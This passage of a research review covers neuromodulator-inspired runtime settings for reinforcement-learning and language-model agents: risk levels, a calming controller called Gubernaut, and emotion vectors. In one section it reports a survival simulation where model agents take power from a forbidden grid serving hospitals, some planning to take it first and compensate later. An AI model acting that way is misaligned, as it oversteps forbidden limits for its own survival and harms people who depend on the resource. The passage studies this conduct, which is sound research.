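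The paper also describes an online switch, in which the settings changed from impulsive to cautious 100 steps into an evaluation episode. By the paper's own protocol, the agent does not learn during evaluation, so the new settings could not have affected its actions. A figure shows the agent moving away from ghosts soon after the switch, but the caption describes the traces as "illustrative." Even if the agent had kept learning, that would not explain such a fast change, because in the training runs, agents with both serotonin coefficients turned on needed about 8,000 to 10,000 more episodes than the baseline before they began to improve.

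*Knobs of the Mind*, a set of conference slides by Fumarola and Ruan (2025), partly solves this problem. In the formula for the deployed agent, the exploration setting is now a real temperature, exp(k), so raising k from 0 to 2 immediately raises the temperature from 1 to 7.4. The dopamine and risk settings still act only through value estimates that stopped changing when training ended. The slides report that removing the risk setting raised the collision rate from 2.5% to 11.7%, but the formula can produce that difference only if the value estimates also came from different training. The abstract for the accompanying demonstration, by Ruan, Fumarola and Torres, nevertheless describes all three settings as knobs that steer a network with locked weights.

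### Settings as inputs

The second version, *Mood Manifolds*, is a new paper with the same main title as the first. In it, Fumarola and Ruan prove that settings that appear only in the loss give no runtime control, and they feed the settings into the policy instead. The three settings are a reward gain, a cost gain and a temperature.

1. At the start of each training episode, the program draws random values for the three settings and keeps them until the episode ends. The reward gain lies between 0.5 and 3, the cost gain between 0.05 and 3, and the temperature setting between 0 and 1. The agent therefore practises under many combinations.

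2. A small network turns the settings into a scale and a shift for each unit in two layers of the policy. If a unit's activity is 2, the scale is 1.5 and the shift is −1, the result is also 2, while a scale of 0.5 with the same shift gives 0. Each unit can thus respond to the same settings in its own way.

3. Two separate critics, which are networks that estimate values, predict future reward and future cost. Training combines them into one value:

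V = reward gain × V_reward − cost gain × V_cost

4. A temperature gate divides the policy's preferences by a temperature that always rises with the temperature setting.

The separate critics allow the same experience to be valued differently under different settings. Suppose a short route offers a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, and a long one a reward of 7 at a cost of 0.5. With a reward gain of 2 and a cost gain of 0.25, the short route is worth 19 and the long one about 13.9. With a reward gain of 1 and a cost gain of 2, the short route is worth 2 and the long one 6. Training teaches the policy to take the short route in the first case and the long one in the second. At runtime, the policy chooses without the critics, and the settings affect it through the scales, shifts and temperature.

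The gate does not quite guarantee that a higher temperature setting makes the agent's choices more random, because the setting also affects the scales and shifts, which could sharpen the policy's preferences and offset the higher temperature. This is easy to check by freezing the agent and comparing its action probabilities on the same observations under different settings.

Layers of this kind are common in robotics. In *MoMo* (2026), a safety preference scales and shifts the layers of a robot arm's planner. Depending on the preference, the arm either lifts a cube well clear of a gate or slides it through. Designers can also add such layers to an existing policy. *SplitAdapter* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose original policy stays frozen while training adjusts only the added layers. These layers initially have no effect on the robot's behaviour. An agent built without runtime settings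 can therefore gain them later, though the new layers need training.

### How much control the inputs give

To compare designs, Fumarola and Ruan changed the settings of each frozen agent and plotted its average reward against its average safety, both scaled from 0 to 1. The score is the area the points cover. A policy with a single point at 0.6 on both scales covers a 0.6 by 0.6 square, an area of 0.36. Adding a second point with a reward of 0.9 and a safety of 0.3 raises the area to 0.45. The score therefore favours agents that offer a wide choice of good trade-offs. The second test environment consists of rooms with lava, spikes and monsters.

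| Agent | Runtime control | Maze | Hazard rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | none | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Settings in the loss only | none | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Temperature only | temperature | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Settings appended to the observation | all three settings | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 64 specialists | choice among 64 policies | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Full design | all three settings | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Putting the settings in the loss worked little better than having no settings. When Fumarola and Ruan varied the settings for a single frozen network, its results stayed in one small cluster.

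The settings can change the agent's behaviour only if the policy takes them as an input, but that alone isn't enough. Simply appending them to the observation failed in three of twelve training runs, producing a policy that behaved almost identically whatever the settings were. Using the settings to scale and shift the policy's layers reduced this to one run in twelve. The full design had no such failures, helped by a training term that penalises the policy for acting the same way under different settings.

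The specialists were 64 separate policies, each trained for one combination of settings. The full design's higher score does not mean it beat each specialist at its own combination, because the score also includes trade-offs that fall between those combinations. Its practical advantage is smoother control, since switching between neighbouring specialists changed the action probabilities about five times as much as the equivalent change in the single policy. The single policy needed only 0.7% more parameters than a policy without settings.

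In a further test, the gains changed during an episode. The agent began in a reward-seeking mode, with a reward gain of 2 and a cost gain of 0.25. When the predicted cost rose far enough above its usual range, an alarm went off and a controller moved the reward gain to 1 and the cost gain to 2 over ten steps. In the maze, the probability of a collision after the alarm fell from 6.1% to 1.7%, and the median distance to the nearest dangerous ghost rose from 2.4 to 5.8 cells. In the hazard rooms, deaths after the alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the agent collected 9.6% less of the remaining reward.

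This is good evidence that a few numbers can redirect a frozen policy, at least in small simulated worlds. It is weaker evidence that the alarm is useful. A constantly cautious agent also avoids collisions, so the alarm's value depends on how much more reward the alarm-driven agent earns at the same level of safety. When the controller raised the cost gain, it also raised the temperature setting from 0.2 to 0.4, which makes the agent's choices more random but not more cautious. In the first version of the project, encouraging random choice without a risk penalty led to a slightly higher collision rate (2.5% compared with 2.1%).

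Fumarola and Ruan also report that a very high cost gain can make the agent stop moving, and that a high temperature makes it dither in narrow corridors. They recommend measuring reward and cost across a grid of settings before use, and limiting how much a controller can change the settings in one step.

The design cannot select some compromises because it adds reward and cost in fixed proportions. Suppose one plan has a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, another has 0 and 0, and a third has 4 and 5. The third plan beats the second only if the cost gain is less than 0.8 times the reward gain, and it beats the first only if the cost gain is more than 1.2 times the reward gain. No combination of gains meets both conditions, so the third plan is never selected, even if an operator would prefer it.

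### Counting only the worst outcomes

A cost gain requires a separate measure of cost. Another approach keeps a single measure of reward and sets how much bad outcomes count. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. As α falls, the agent ignores more of the good outcomes and becomes more cautious.

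Suppose option A pays 10 with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise loses 50, while option B always pays 3. On average, A is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so an agent that goes by the average chooses A. If α is 0.2, only the worst fifth of outcomes counts. Half of that fifth consists of losses of 50 and half of gains of 10, so A is worth −20 and the agent chooses B. For any α of at least 0.1, the value of A is

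CVaR = 10 − 6/α

This equals 3 when α is 6/7, so the agent prefers A when it counts more than roughly the worst 86% of outcomes, and B when it counts fewer.

To apply this rule, the agent needs an estimate of the distribution of possible outcomes for each action. Distributional learners store this distribution, and some dopamine cells may do something similar. The network in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) takes a fraction between 0 and 1 as an input and returns the corresponding point in the distribution. For an input of 0.1, it returns the value that the outcome falls below 10% of the time. Averaging the outputs over all fractions from 0 to 1 gives the ordinary value of an action, and averaging only over those from 0 to α gives its CVaR. Changing α can therefore change the agent's choices without changing any weights.

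The method works when the agent can score every available action and pick the best, but a robot that steers continuously has too many possible actions to score. Choi, Dance and colleagues therefore made the risk level, α, an input to the policy and varied it during training (*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, 2021), much as Fumarola and Ruan later did with their settings. In simulation with sparse sensors, a wheeled robot averaged 0.19 collisions per episode at α = 0.25 and 0.55 at α = 1. In two runs through a real office, it had no collisions at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75, while a robot with a standard policy had five.

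### A drone that adjusts its own caution

In these designs, a person sets the risk level, α. Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, built a regulator that changes it in flight. Their 27.5-gram drone senses obstacles with only four laser beams, so it often cannot detect what lies ahead. The drone uses a quantile network with fixed weights. At each step, the regulator measures how widely the worse half of the network's predicted outcomes spreads below the median. When this spread, U, rises, the regulator lowers α and the drone flies more cautiously.

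The published algorithm adds up the changes in U from step to step. Because successive changes cancel, the total depends only on the current U and the starting point. With the researchers' settings, the rule simplifies to

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(U − c))

where c is a constant fixed at the start of the flight. If c is 5, α is 0.98 when U is 1, 0.55 when U is 5, and 0.12 when U is 9. The regulator therefore has no memory, unlike the slow accumulator suggested by cortisol. If the drone flies out of a cluttered area and U drops, its caution disappears at once.

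The formula also fails when a crash is more than 50% likely. The worse half of the outcomes then consists entirely of crashes with similar values, so U falls towards zero and the drone stops being cautious.

Liu and colleagues compared the regulator with fixed risk levels in 100 simulated layouts, each with 12 obstacles. Every run succeeded, ended in a collision or ran out of time.

| Risk level α | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
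|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

The adaptive drone succeeded on only three more layouts than the drone with the best fixed level, which could easily be chance. It is more persuasive that the adaptive drone collided about as rarely as the most cautious drone while flying much faster. With only two obstacles, all the agents did about equally well.

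The researchers also flew each version 15 times through real rooms that contained artificial trees, boards and cylinders. The adaptive drone and the one with α fixed at 0.1 never collided, and the adaptive drone took 14% to 20% less time. The drone with α fixed at 1 collided five times. No version could get out of a U-shaped obstacle, probably because training had rarely included one, and changing the risk level could not supply a skill the policy had not learned.

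### Does adapting the level help?

In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later tested Liu's rule and found no advantage over a well-chosen fixed level. On a similar simulated drone task, the rule succeeded 68.7% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the best fixed level, and the collision rates were almost the same. An operator might not know the best fixed level in advance, so coming close to it is still useful. But on a simulated boat in the most difficult waters, Liu's rule succeeded 65.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for using the average (an α of 1).

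Fixed levels could also make the boat far too cautious. In the easiest waters, it succeeded 92.7% of the time with an α of 1 but 30.7% with an α of 0.25. Zhang and colleagues explain that a low α discards most of what the agent has learned about possible outcomes. Suppose one action has a 30% chance of a crash and another a 90% chance. With an α of 0.25, the agent considers only the worst quarter of each action's outcomes. These are all crashes for both actions, so it has no reason to prefer the safer one.

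Zhang and colleagues suspected that training was part of the problem, because earlier methods kept the risk level fixed for a whole episode during training but varied it within an episode at runtime. Fumarola and Ruan did the same, although their agent still responded to the alarm. Zhang and colleagues instead varied how much weight the agent gave to different outcomes from one decision to the next, mostly early in training. At runtime, they replaced this adaptive rule with constant caution, giving somewhat more weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones.

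On the drone task, the new training raised success with the best fixed risk level from 70.2% to 84.0%, and the new runtime rule added only 0.3 points. In the most difficult waters, the training raised success with an α of 1 from 73.3% to 82.7%, and the runtime rule raised it further to 86.7%. Most of the improvement in these simulations therefore came from better training rather than from the new way of setting the risk level at runtime.

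Another approach is to find the best level by trial and error, as Agent57 did with its settings. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained several policies for a robot dog, each with a different degree of caution, and let a bandit algorithm choose among them based on the reward they earned. Across eight simulated environments, the most cautious policy did best with delayed commands and on rough ground, a moderately cautious one with changes in friction, and standard PPO on a slope.

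Given three of the policies on the real robot, the bandit settled on the one with the highest reward within about two minutes on flat ground and on a ramp. It also chose among them on artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Policy | Stayed upright on the grass | Reward per second | Bandit's final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious (α = 0.05) | 85% | 1.01 | 0% |
| Moderately cautious (α = 0.25) | 60% | 1.14 | 53% |
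| Standard PPO | 55% | 1.09 | 47% |

The bandit measured reward, so it ruled out the safest policy, which earned the least. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge this limitation. A regulator meant to prevent accidents needs to measure accident risk directly, even if the agent's reward already includes some penalty for accidents.

The timing of changes also matters. *SafeMind* (2026) describes a walking robot whose caution rises within a few control cycles when it steps onto slippery ground or rubble, then falls slowly as its footing stabilises. This combines the fast response that cortisol lacks with the slow recovery that Liu's rule lacks. The slow recovery keeps caution from falling too early, but the robot loses some speed.

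### What remains biological

Once the settings are ordinary inputs, very little of the design depends on neuroscience. Choi's robot had a runtime risk level without any reference to the brain, and conditioning a policy on preferences was already established. Fumarola and Ruan dropped the chemical names from their settings in the second version and describe neuromodulation as a guide to naming, not as a model they tried to reproduce. Renaming the cost gain "serotonin" would change nothing, because the policy learns how to respond to the number from the rewards and costs in training.

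The general arrangement is still similar in that a few numbers reach many units and each unit responds in its own way, as cells with different receptors do. Scaling a unit also resembles the gain account of norepinephrine. In a simple network, multiplying a unit's total input by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying each of its incoming weights by 1.5. The network therefore behaves as if its weights had changed, although the stored values stay fixed.

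Benjamin, Daruwalla and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Weight Manifold*, take this idea further. They point out that neuromodulators alter the properties of neurons and synapses, whereas engineers usually just give a network an extra input. In the simplest version of their design, every weight has two stored values, P₁ and P₂, and a setting s between 0 and 1 blends them:

weight = (1 − s)P₁ + sP₂

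If the stored values are 0.2 and 0.6, the weight is 0.2 when s is 0 and 0.4 when s is 0.5. For rotated images, the weights follow a loop instead of a line, so a full turn returns them to their starting values. The network learned to classify images at a limited set of angles. It then did better across all angles than the same network with the angle as an extra input, especially when training had covered only a few angles.

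This is the best evidence among these designs that a feature borrowed from neuromodulation can improve an artificial network. However, the network classifies images rather than choosing actions, and the method depends on knowing how the tasks are related, as with angles that form a circle. Benjamin and colleagues also avoid modelling any particular chemical. Their result supports changing many weights together through one setting, but it does not show what a regulator should measure or when it should change that setting.

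## Can an outside controller regulate a language-model agent this way?

An outside controller can change how a language-model agent behaves, mainly by changing the text the model receives. Nobody has shown that a controller with brain-like dynamics does this better than a fixed instruction. Gubernaut, the best-developed example, made several models calmer under attack, but its developer has not yet compared it with telling the models to stay calm.

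### Settings around a fixed model

Most developers use a language model through a provider's API, so they cannot access its weights. A controller that works through the API can still change five things.

| Setting | What it changes | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | how random the choice of each token is | some newer models ignore or reject it |
| Instructions | how the model should approach its task | the model may not follow them |
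| Reasoning effort | how long the model works before it answers | usually a few levels, not a continuous scale |
| Memory | which earlier information returns to the prompt | has no effect until the agent retrieves it |
| Stopping rule | when the agent finishes, gives up or asks a person | needs a reliable measure of doubt |

Temperature is the only one of these in Doya's original scheme, and providers have begun to withdraw it. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Developers can instead set an effort level, the nearest equivalent of the decision threshold that dopamine may control. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the models that adapt the length of their reasoning to the task, with effort as a guide. These models return an error if a developer asks for an exact reasoning budget.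 Developers can still set a hard limit on output, but according to Anthropic's *Migration guide* it covers both reasoning and answer, so a tight limit can cut the answer short.

### Token temperature is not exploration

In reinforcement learning, the softmax rule compares the estimated values of complete actions. A language model applies the same rule to tokens, but it scores each token by how well it continues the text rather than by the reward an action is expected to bring. An action usually consists of many tokens, so a higher temperature may change the wording without changing the plan.

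Suppose an agent can search the kitchen or the cellar. It has five ways of writing "search the kitchen", each with a probability of 19%, and one way of writing "search the cellar", with a probability of 5%. If we treat each phrase as a single token, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the cellar's share to 9%. Even at an infinite temperature it reaches only 17%, because five of the six phrases lead to the kitchen. If the temperature were applied to the two plans instead of the phrases, the cellar's share would be 19% at a temperature of 2 and would approach 50% as the temperature rose further.

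The risk of a damaging mistake also grows with the length of the output. If a higher temperature gives each token a 0.5% chance of being a damaging mistake, a 200-token plan has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested temperature on two kinds of task. In the first, a model repeatedly chose among five buttons, one of which paid off 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. In the second, TextWorld, the model played text games by typing commands such as "open the wooden door". The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

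| Method | Choices of the best button | TextWorld score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 10% | 39.4 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 10% | 30.7 |
| Temperature 1 | 13% | 14.3 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 68% | 0 |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 70% | 0 |
| DORA | 70% | 44.7 |

A high temperature helped in the button task, where an action is little more than a label and token temperature acts almost directly on the choice, but in TextWorld it produced invalid or incoherent commands.

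Gurjar and colleagues' method, DORA, moves the randomness to whole actions. When the agent explores, the model lists 20 candidate actions, and the program removes any already tried in the same situation. Each remaining candidate gets a score s, which is high if the model assigns its tokens high probability on average and no token has an unusually low probability. The program then applies the softmax rule to these scores, with an inverse temperature λ.

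With DORA, the agent also got stuck less often. It repeated an action in the same situation 185 times across the TextWorld tasks, compared with more than 600 times for each of the other prompting methods.

An outside controller could set λ, although the model chose it in the TextWorld tests. The score still measures how plausible the model rates an action, not how much reward the action brings. The method also needs token probabilities, which most commercial interfaces do not provide.

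Temperature may have little effect even when an action is a single token. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets by replying X or Y. When both planets gave rewards equally often, the models tended to stick with one, and raising the temperature from 0 to 2 mostly didn't change this. A large gap between the two token scores would explain it. With a gap of 10, the less likely letter appears 0.005% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 0.7% at 2. Gemini was the exception, and the extra randomness made its choices worse. When one planet was clearly better, Gemini chose it 98% of the time at a temperature of 0 but 65% at 2.

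Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found no systematic change in models' exploration strategies across temperatures. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that, in a game about combining elements to make new ones, higher temperatures led models to try more new combinations, most of which produced nothing.

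Temperature works better when a designer applies it to the right part of the process. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) has the model write a strategy before it acts, and exploration was strongest with a high temperature for the strategy and a lower one for everything after it. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), one call to the model samples a guess about how the environment works, and the temperature of that call strongly affected how well the agent explored. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) placed the model inside a standard bandit algorithm and got its best results with a temperature that fell over time.

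A designer could also have the language model propose plans and ordinary code choose among them, with a temperature that a regulator controls. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that language models were useful for suggesting candidates from a large set of meaningful options, but worse than simple linear regression at using past results to choose.

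### When to stop or ask for help

A controller can also adjust how much doubt an agent tolerates before it does something other than answer. The simplest rule is to ask a person when

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

If the penalty is 100 for a mistake and 5 for asking a question, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake exceeds 5%. If the penalty for a mistake rises to 500, it should ask when the chance exceeds 1%. The difficult part is estimating that chance.

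In *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, Ruffenach (2026) runs a small model several times with random variation inside it. If every run is split evenly between two answers, the text may be ambiguous. If each run strongly favors one answer but the runs disagree, the model hasn't learned enough to determine the answer. Both cases give the same average prediction, so the controller also measures disagreement between runs, much as Lee's bandit agent used an ensemble. It then chooses whether to answer, deliberate further, look something up or abstain. Ruffenach reports that the benefits outweighed the extra resources used, but the model only predicted the next token in short stories.

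*S-AI-Recursive* (Slaoui, 2026) uses two invented hormones, Clarifine for confidence and Confusionin for remaining uncertainty, to decide when a puzzle solver that is not a language model should stop. The solver stops once its state has settled, confidence is high and uncertainty is low. On mazes it averaged 11.3 steps and solved no fewer mazes than a solver that always took 20. Because the comparison was with a fixed number of steps, the result supports stopping early but not the hormone design in particular.

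### How Gubernaut works

Gubernaut applies the idea of a slow internal signal to conversations. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, set out to stop agents from becoming defensive or hostile when users attack them. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads each message and gives it an intensity I from 0 to 1 and a valence v from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). Fixed code turns these numbers into a measure of provocation, P, and adds it to a running total called arousal:

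P = I × max(0, −v)

arousal ← arousal + gP − d

The gain g and the decay d are constants, and the code keeps arousal within fixed limits. An intense but friendly message has a P of 0, so arousal falls. When arousal is high, the controller instructs the main model to respond to the evidence and not mirror hostility, and it lowers the temperature limit. One very hostile message can trigger this response immediately. If the latest message after an attack is not hostile, the controller sends the model a message for a few turns that the tension is over. A separate signal detects repetition and prompts the model to try a new approach.

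Sharma has not published the constants, so the example below uses invented ones: a gain of 0.5, a decay of 0.1, a threshold of 0.4 and a recovery period of two turns. It leaves out repetition and a step that rescales the controller's signals.

| Turn | Message | I | v | P | Arousal | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polite question | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | normal |
| 2 | complaint | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | normal |
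| 3 | insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.25 | normal |
| 4 | second insult | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | stay calm; low temperature |
| 5 | emotional apology | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 | the tension is over |
| 6 | friendly request | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | the tension is over |
| 7 | ordinary question | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 | normal |

The two insults are identical, but only the second crosses the threshold. With these constants, arousal rises only when P is above 0.2. A user who stays mildly hostile, at intensity 0.4 and valence −0.4, would not trigger the controller however long the conversation lasted.

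Sharma's first version added up intensity without considering valence, so it counted an emotional apology as further pressure. With the invented constants, the apology in turn 5 would have raised arousal by 0.25 instead of lowering it by 0.1. Adding valence corrected the arousal value, but the model's replies stayed defensive, probably because the earlier argument was still in its prompt. Sharma therefore added the message that the tension was over. It then appeared in the middle of attacks, until Sharma restricted it to turns when the user was not hostile.

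The controller's code doesn't process text, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. But a small model produces the controller's input numbers from the text, and a message that causes errors in those numbers also causes errors in the controller's output. Sharma acknowledges that an attack written in a warm tone can pass as friendly, because valence measures tone, not intent.

### What the tests found

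Sharma tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, each with and without Gubernaut. The models answered 17 single messages, most of them provocative, and went through five scripted ten-turn conversations. The same four models rated every reply for reactivity on a scale from 1 (calm) to 5. On the single messages, replies with Gubernaut were rated calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13.

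| Model | Reactivity when provoked, without Gubernaut | Average reduction on single messages | Judges with a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.67 | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.13 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.50 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.46 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Sharma had set a stricter criterion in advance, which required a calmer result in all 16 combinations of model and judge. It was not met, because Gemini's ratings of GPT-5.5 did not show a calmer result. The 16 results are also not independent, because all four judges rated the same replies from each model.

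Sharma attributes the near-absent effect on GPT-5.5 to the model already being calm, which left little to improve. But Grok was almost as calm and improved nearly five times as much. GPT-5.5 also does not accept temperature settings, so only the instructions could affect it, while the temperature limit may have affected the other models too. The test did not vary the instructions and the temperature limit separately.

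In the conversations that ended with apologies, arousal rose during the attack and then fell for all four models. The formula lowers arousal whenever a message isn't hostile, so the fall mainly confirms that the small model recognised the apologies as friendly. The replies are better evidence, and the judges rated those with Gubernaut as calm or nearly calm after the apologies. In another script, the user flattered the model and then turned contemptuous. Three models drifted less towards talking about themselves with Gubernaut than without it, but Claude Opus 4.8 drifted more.

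The most important missing comparison is between Gubernaut and a fixed "stay calm" instruction. The models without Gubernaut had only a plain assistant prompt, while Gubernaut's normal instruction already calls for calm, evidence-based replies. Sharma calls this comparison the priority for future work, and predicts that a fixed instruction would either weaken during a long attack or keep the model from warming up again after an apology. That isn't certain, because the model would still have access to the whole conversation, including the apology.

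A bug in an early practice run suggests that fixed instructions account for at least part of the effect. The bug dropped the valence score, so P was always zero and hostility never triggered the controller, but the system still passed its criteria. Sharma attributes this to the calm normal instruction, a lower temperature and a document describing the model's identity and values.

Sharma founded Gubernaut Research, which develops the system, and ran the evaluation without outside funding. The replies and ratings are public, so others can rate the replies again, but the prompts, test messages, scoring instructions and constants are not. No human judges have rated the replies.

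### Telling an agent that its cortisol is high

Gubernaut never shows the model its arousal score. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) instead described the agent's "hormones" to it in words.

In the simulation, four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a small shared battery, give power to each other, or take 10 units from a forbidden grid that supplies hospitals and homes. In the scarcest version, each agent starts with 10 units and needs 12.5. The battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each takes 2.5.

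The program gives each agent a cortisol score, which stands for guilt:

cortisol ← max(0, cortisol − 1) + 10 if the agent has just used the grid

The score cannot exceed 10. A second score, named after endorphins, the body's natural painkillers, rises when agents share power or meet. When cortisol is high, the next prompt includes a line that begins "High Cortisol: I feel a strong sense of guilt" and then describes an impulse to put things right. One version also stores a memory of the event. For comparison, a prompt-only version tells agents from the start that they feel guilty when they use the grid.

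Mohammadi and Yavari tried this on two of the models that had used the grid most, with ten runs per condition. The table shows the percentage of turns on which agents used the grid.

| Model and starting power | No intervention | Prompt only | Hormone messages | Hormone messages and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, high | 47 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, medium | 65 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
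| Gemini 2.0 Flash, low | 69 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, high | 37 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, medium | 53 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, low | 60 | 40 | 13 | 8 |

The messages had a large effect compared with no intervention. Without the memory, however, they clearly beat the fixed prompt only for Qwen under scarcity. With high starting power, the fixed prompt did better for both models. Mohammadi and Yavari emphasise the Qwen result and report that agents with the fixed prompt sometimes planned to use the grid first and make up for it later. Adding the memory improved every result, but the prompt-only agents had no similar record of their past actions.

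The signal also comes too late to prevent a first offence. Under scarcity, Qwen with both messages and memory used the grid 3.9 times per game on average, or about once per agent. After that first use, restraint was easy, because 10 extra units are more than enough to survive the remaining turns. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether simulated guilt would restrain an agent that still needed the power.

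### Regulation or role-play?

Both systems regulate the model mainly through text. Gubernaut gives the model instructions on how to respond, while the cortisol message describes a feeling and leaves the model to infer what someone with that feeling would do. The model can play this part because its training data includes a great deal of writing about guilt and stress. Models contain internal activity related to emotion, but the experiment did not measure whether the message changed it.

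A language model receives the name of the setting as well as its value, whereas the trained policies in simulated mazes receive only a number. One model might associate "high cortisol" with guilt and another with panic, and real cortisol is not a guilt signal. Mohammadi and Yavari chose the label for convenience and always paired it with a sentence about guilt, so their results cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the sentence.

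A follow-up could separate them by changing one element at a time:

- Keep the sentence about guilt but replace "cortisol" with a meaningless label. If behaviour stays the same, the name was irrelevant.
- Keep "High Cortisol" but remove the sentence. If behaviour still changes, the model is responding to what it associates with the word.
- Send the same messages equally often but at random times. If they work just as well, the code that tracks cortisol adds nothing.

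Role-play can still be useful if it changes behaviour reliably, but a direct instruction such as "do not use the grid again, and return what you can" is easier to check and leaves less for the model to interpret.

### ZenBrain and the control of memory

In an agent whose weights are fixed, memory is the closest thing to a learning rate, because it determines how much of the agent's experience affects its later behaviour. *ZenBrain* (Bering, 2026) describes a memory system with four numerical channels named after neuromodulators. Norepinephrine sets a learning rate, dopamine sets a bias towards exploration, serotonin sets how patiently memories are consolidated, and acetylcholine sets how much attention new information gets. Each channel has a slowly changing background level and bursts that halve every five minutes, and dopamine and serotonin partly oppose each other.

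These names stay in the code, so the model has no role to play. One part of the design shows how such a channel could control memory. When new information differs from a stored fact by an amount D, between 0 and 1, the system adjusts the difference:

adjusted D = D × (1 + 0.3 × norepinephrine − 0.2 × serotonin)

If the adjusted value is between 0.1 and 0.3, the system makes a small edit to the stored fact. Between 0.3 and 0.7, it merges the old and new information. Suppose D is 0.28 and serotonin is 0.5. With norepinephrine also at 0.5, the adjusted value is 0.29 and the system makes a small edit. With norepinephrine at 0.9, it is 0.33 and the system merges. (Bering's code first subtracts 0.1 if the old and new information come from different sessions.)

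Bering published a corrected version of the paper in October 2026 after an audit. The corrected version states that none of the four channel outputs reaches any other part of the production system. The part that updates stored facts can take channel levels as an input, but it cannot record its updates because it writes to database columns that do not exist.

The paper's evidence for the channels comes from a simulation with simplified stand-ins for the real components. Removing the neuromodulator stand-in reduced a combined score for retention and retrieval by 0.1% under moderate conditions and by 83% under the most demanding ones. In a separate test on 500 questions about long conversations, ZenBrain answered 47.7% correctly, and two competing systems scored 48.4% and 47.2%. That test used a short scoring program instead of the full system, so it didn't test the channels either. Bering's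 business develops ZenBrain and is building products on it, though the corrected paper is unusually open about these faults.

A simple check would have revealed the missing connection. It involves moving one channel from its lowest to its highest value, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the agent stores, retrieves or does anything differently.

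## Do language models already contain signals that work like neuromodulators?

Language models contain internal signals that can each shift many kinds of behaviour, as a neuromodulator can. Unlike a neuromodulator, these signals follow the text the model is processing and have no lasting background level. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identifies 171 of these signals in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and calls them emotion vectors, because each represents an emotion concept such as "calm" or "desperate". The term describes how the model represents these concepts and how they affect its output, not whether the model feels anything.

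### How to find an emotion vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers read and update. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts correspond to directions. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the directions of emotion concepts in four steps:

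1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. The researchers fed the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. For each emotion, they averaged over its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which removes whatever the stories have in common.
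4. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

Suppose there were only two activations. If the calm stories average (3, 5) and all the stories average (1, 1), the difference is (2, 4). If neutral text varies mainly in the first number, the last step sets that number to zero, so the "calm" vector is (0, 4).

The largest differences among the 171 vectors match valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (subdued to intense), two dimensions psychologists use to describe emotions. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the correlation with those ratings was 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised, because a simple model of word meanings might well produce a similar result.

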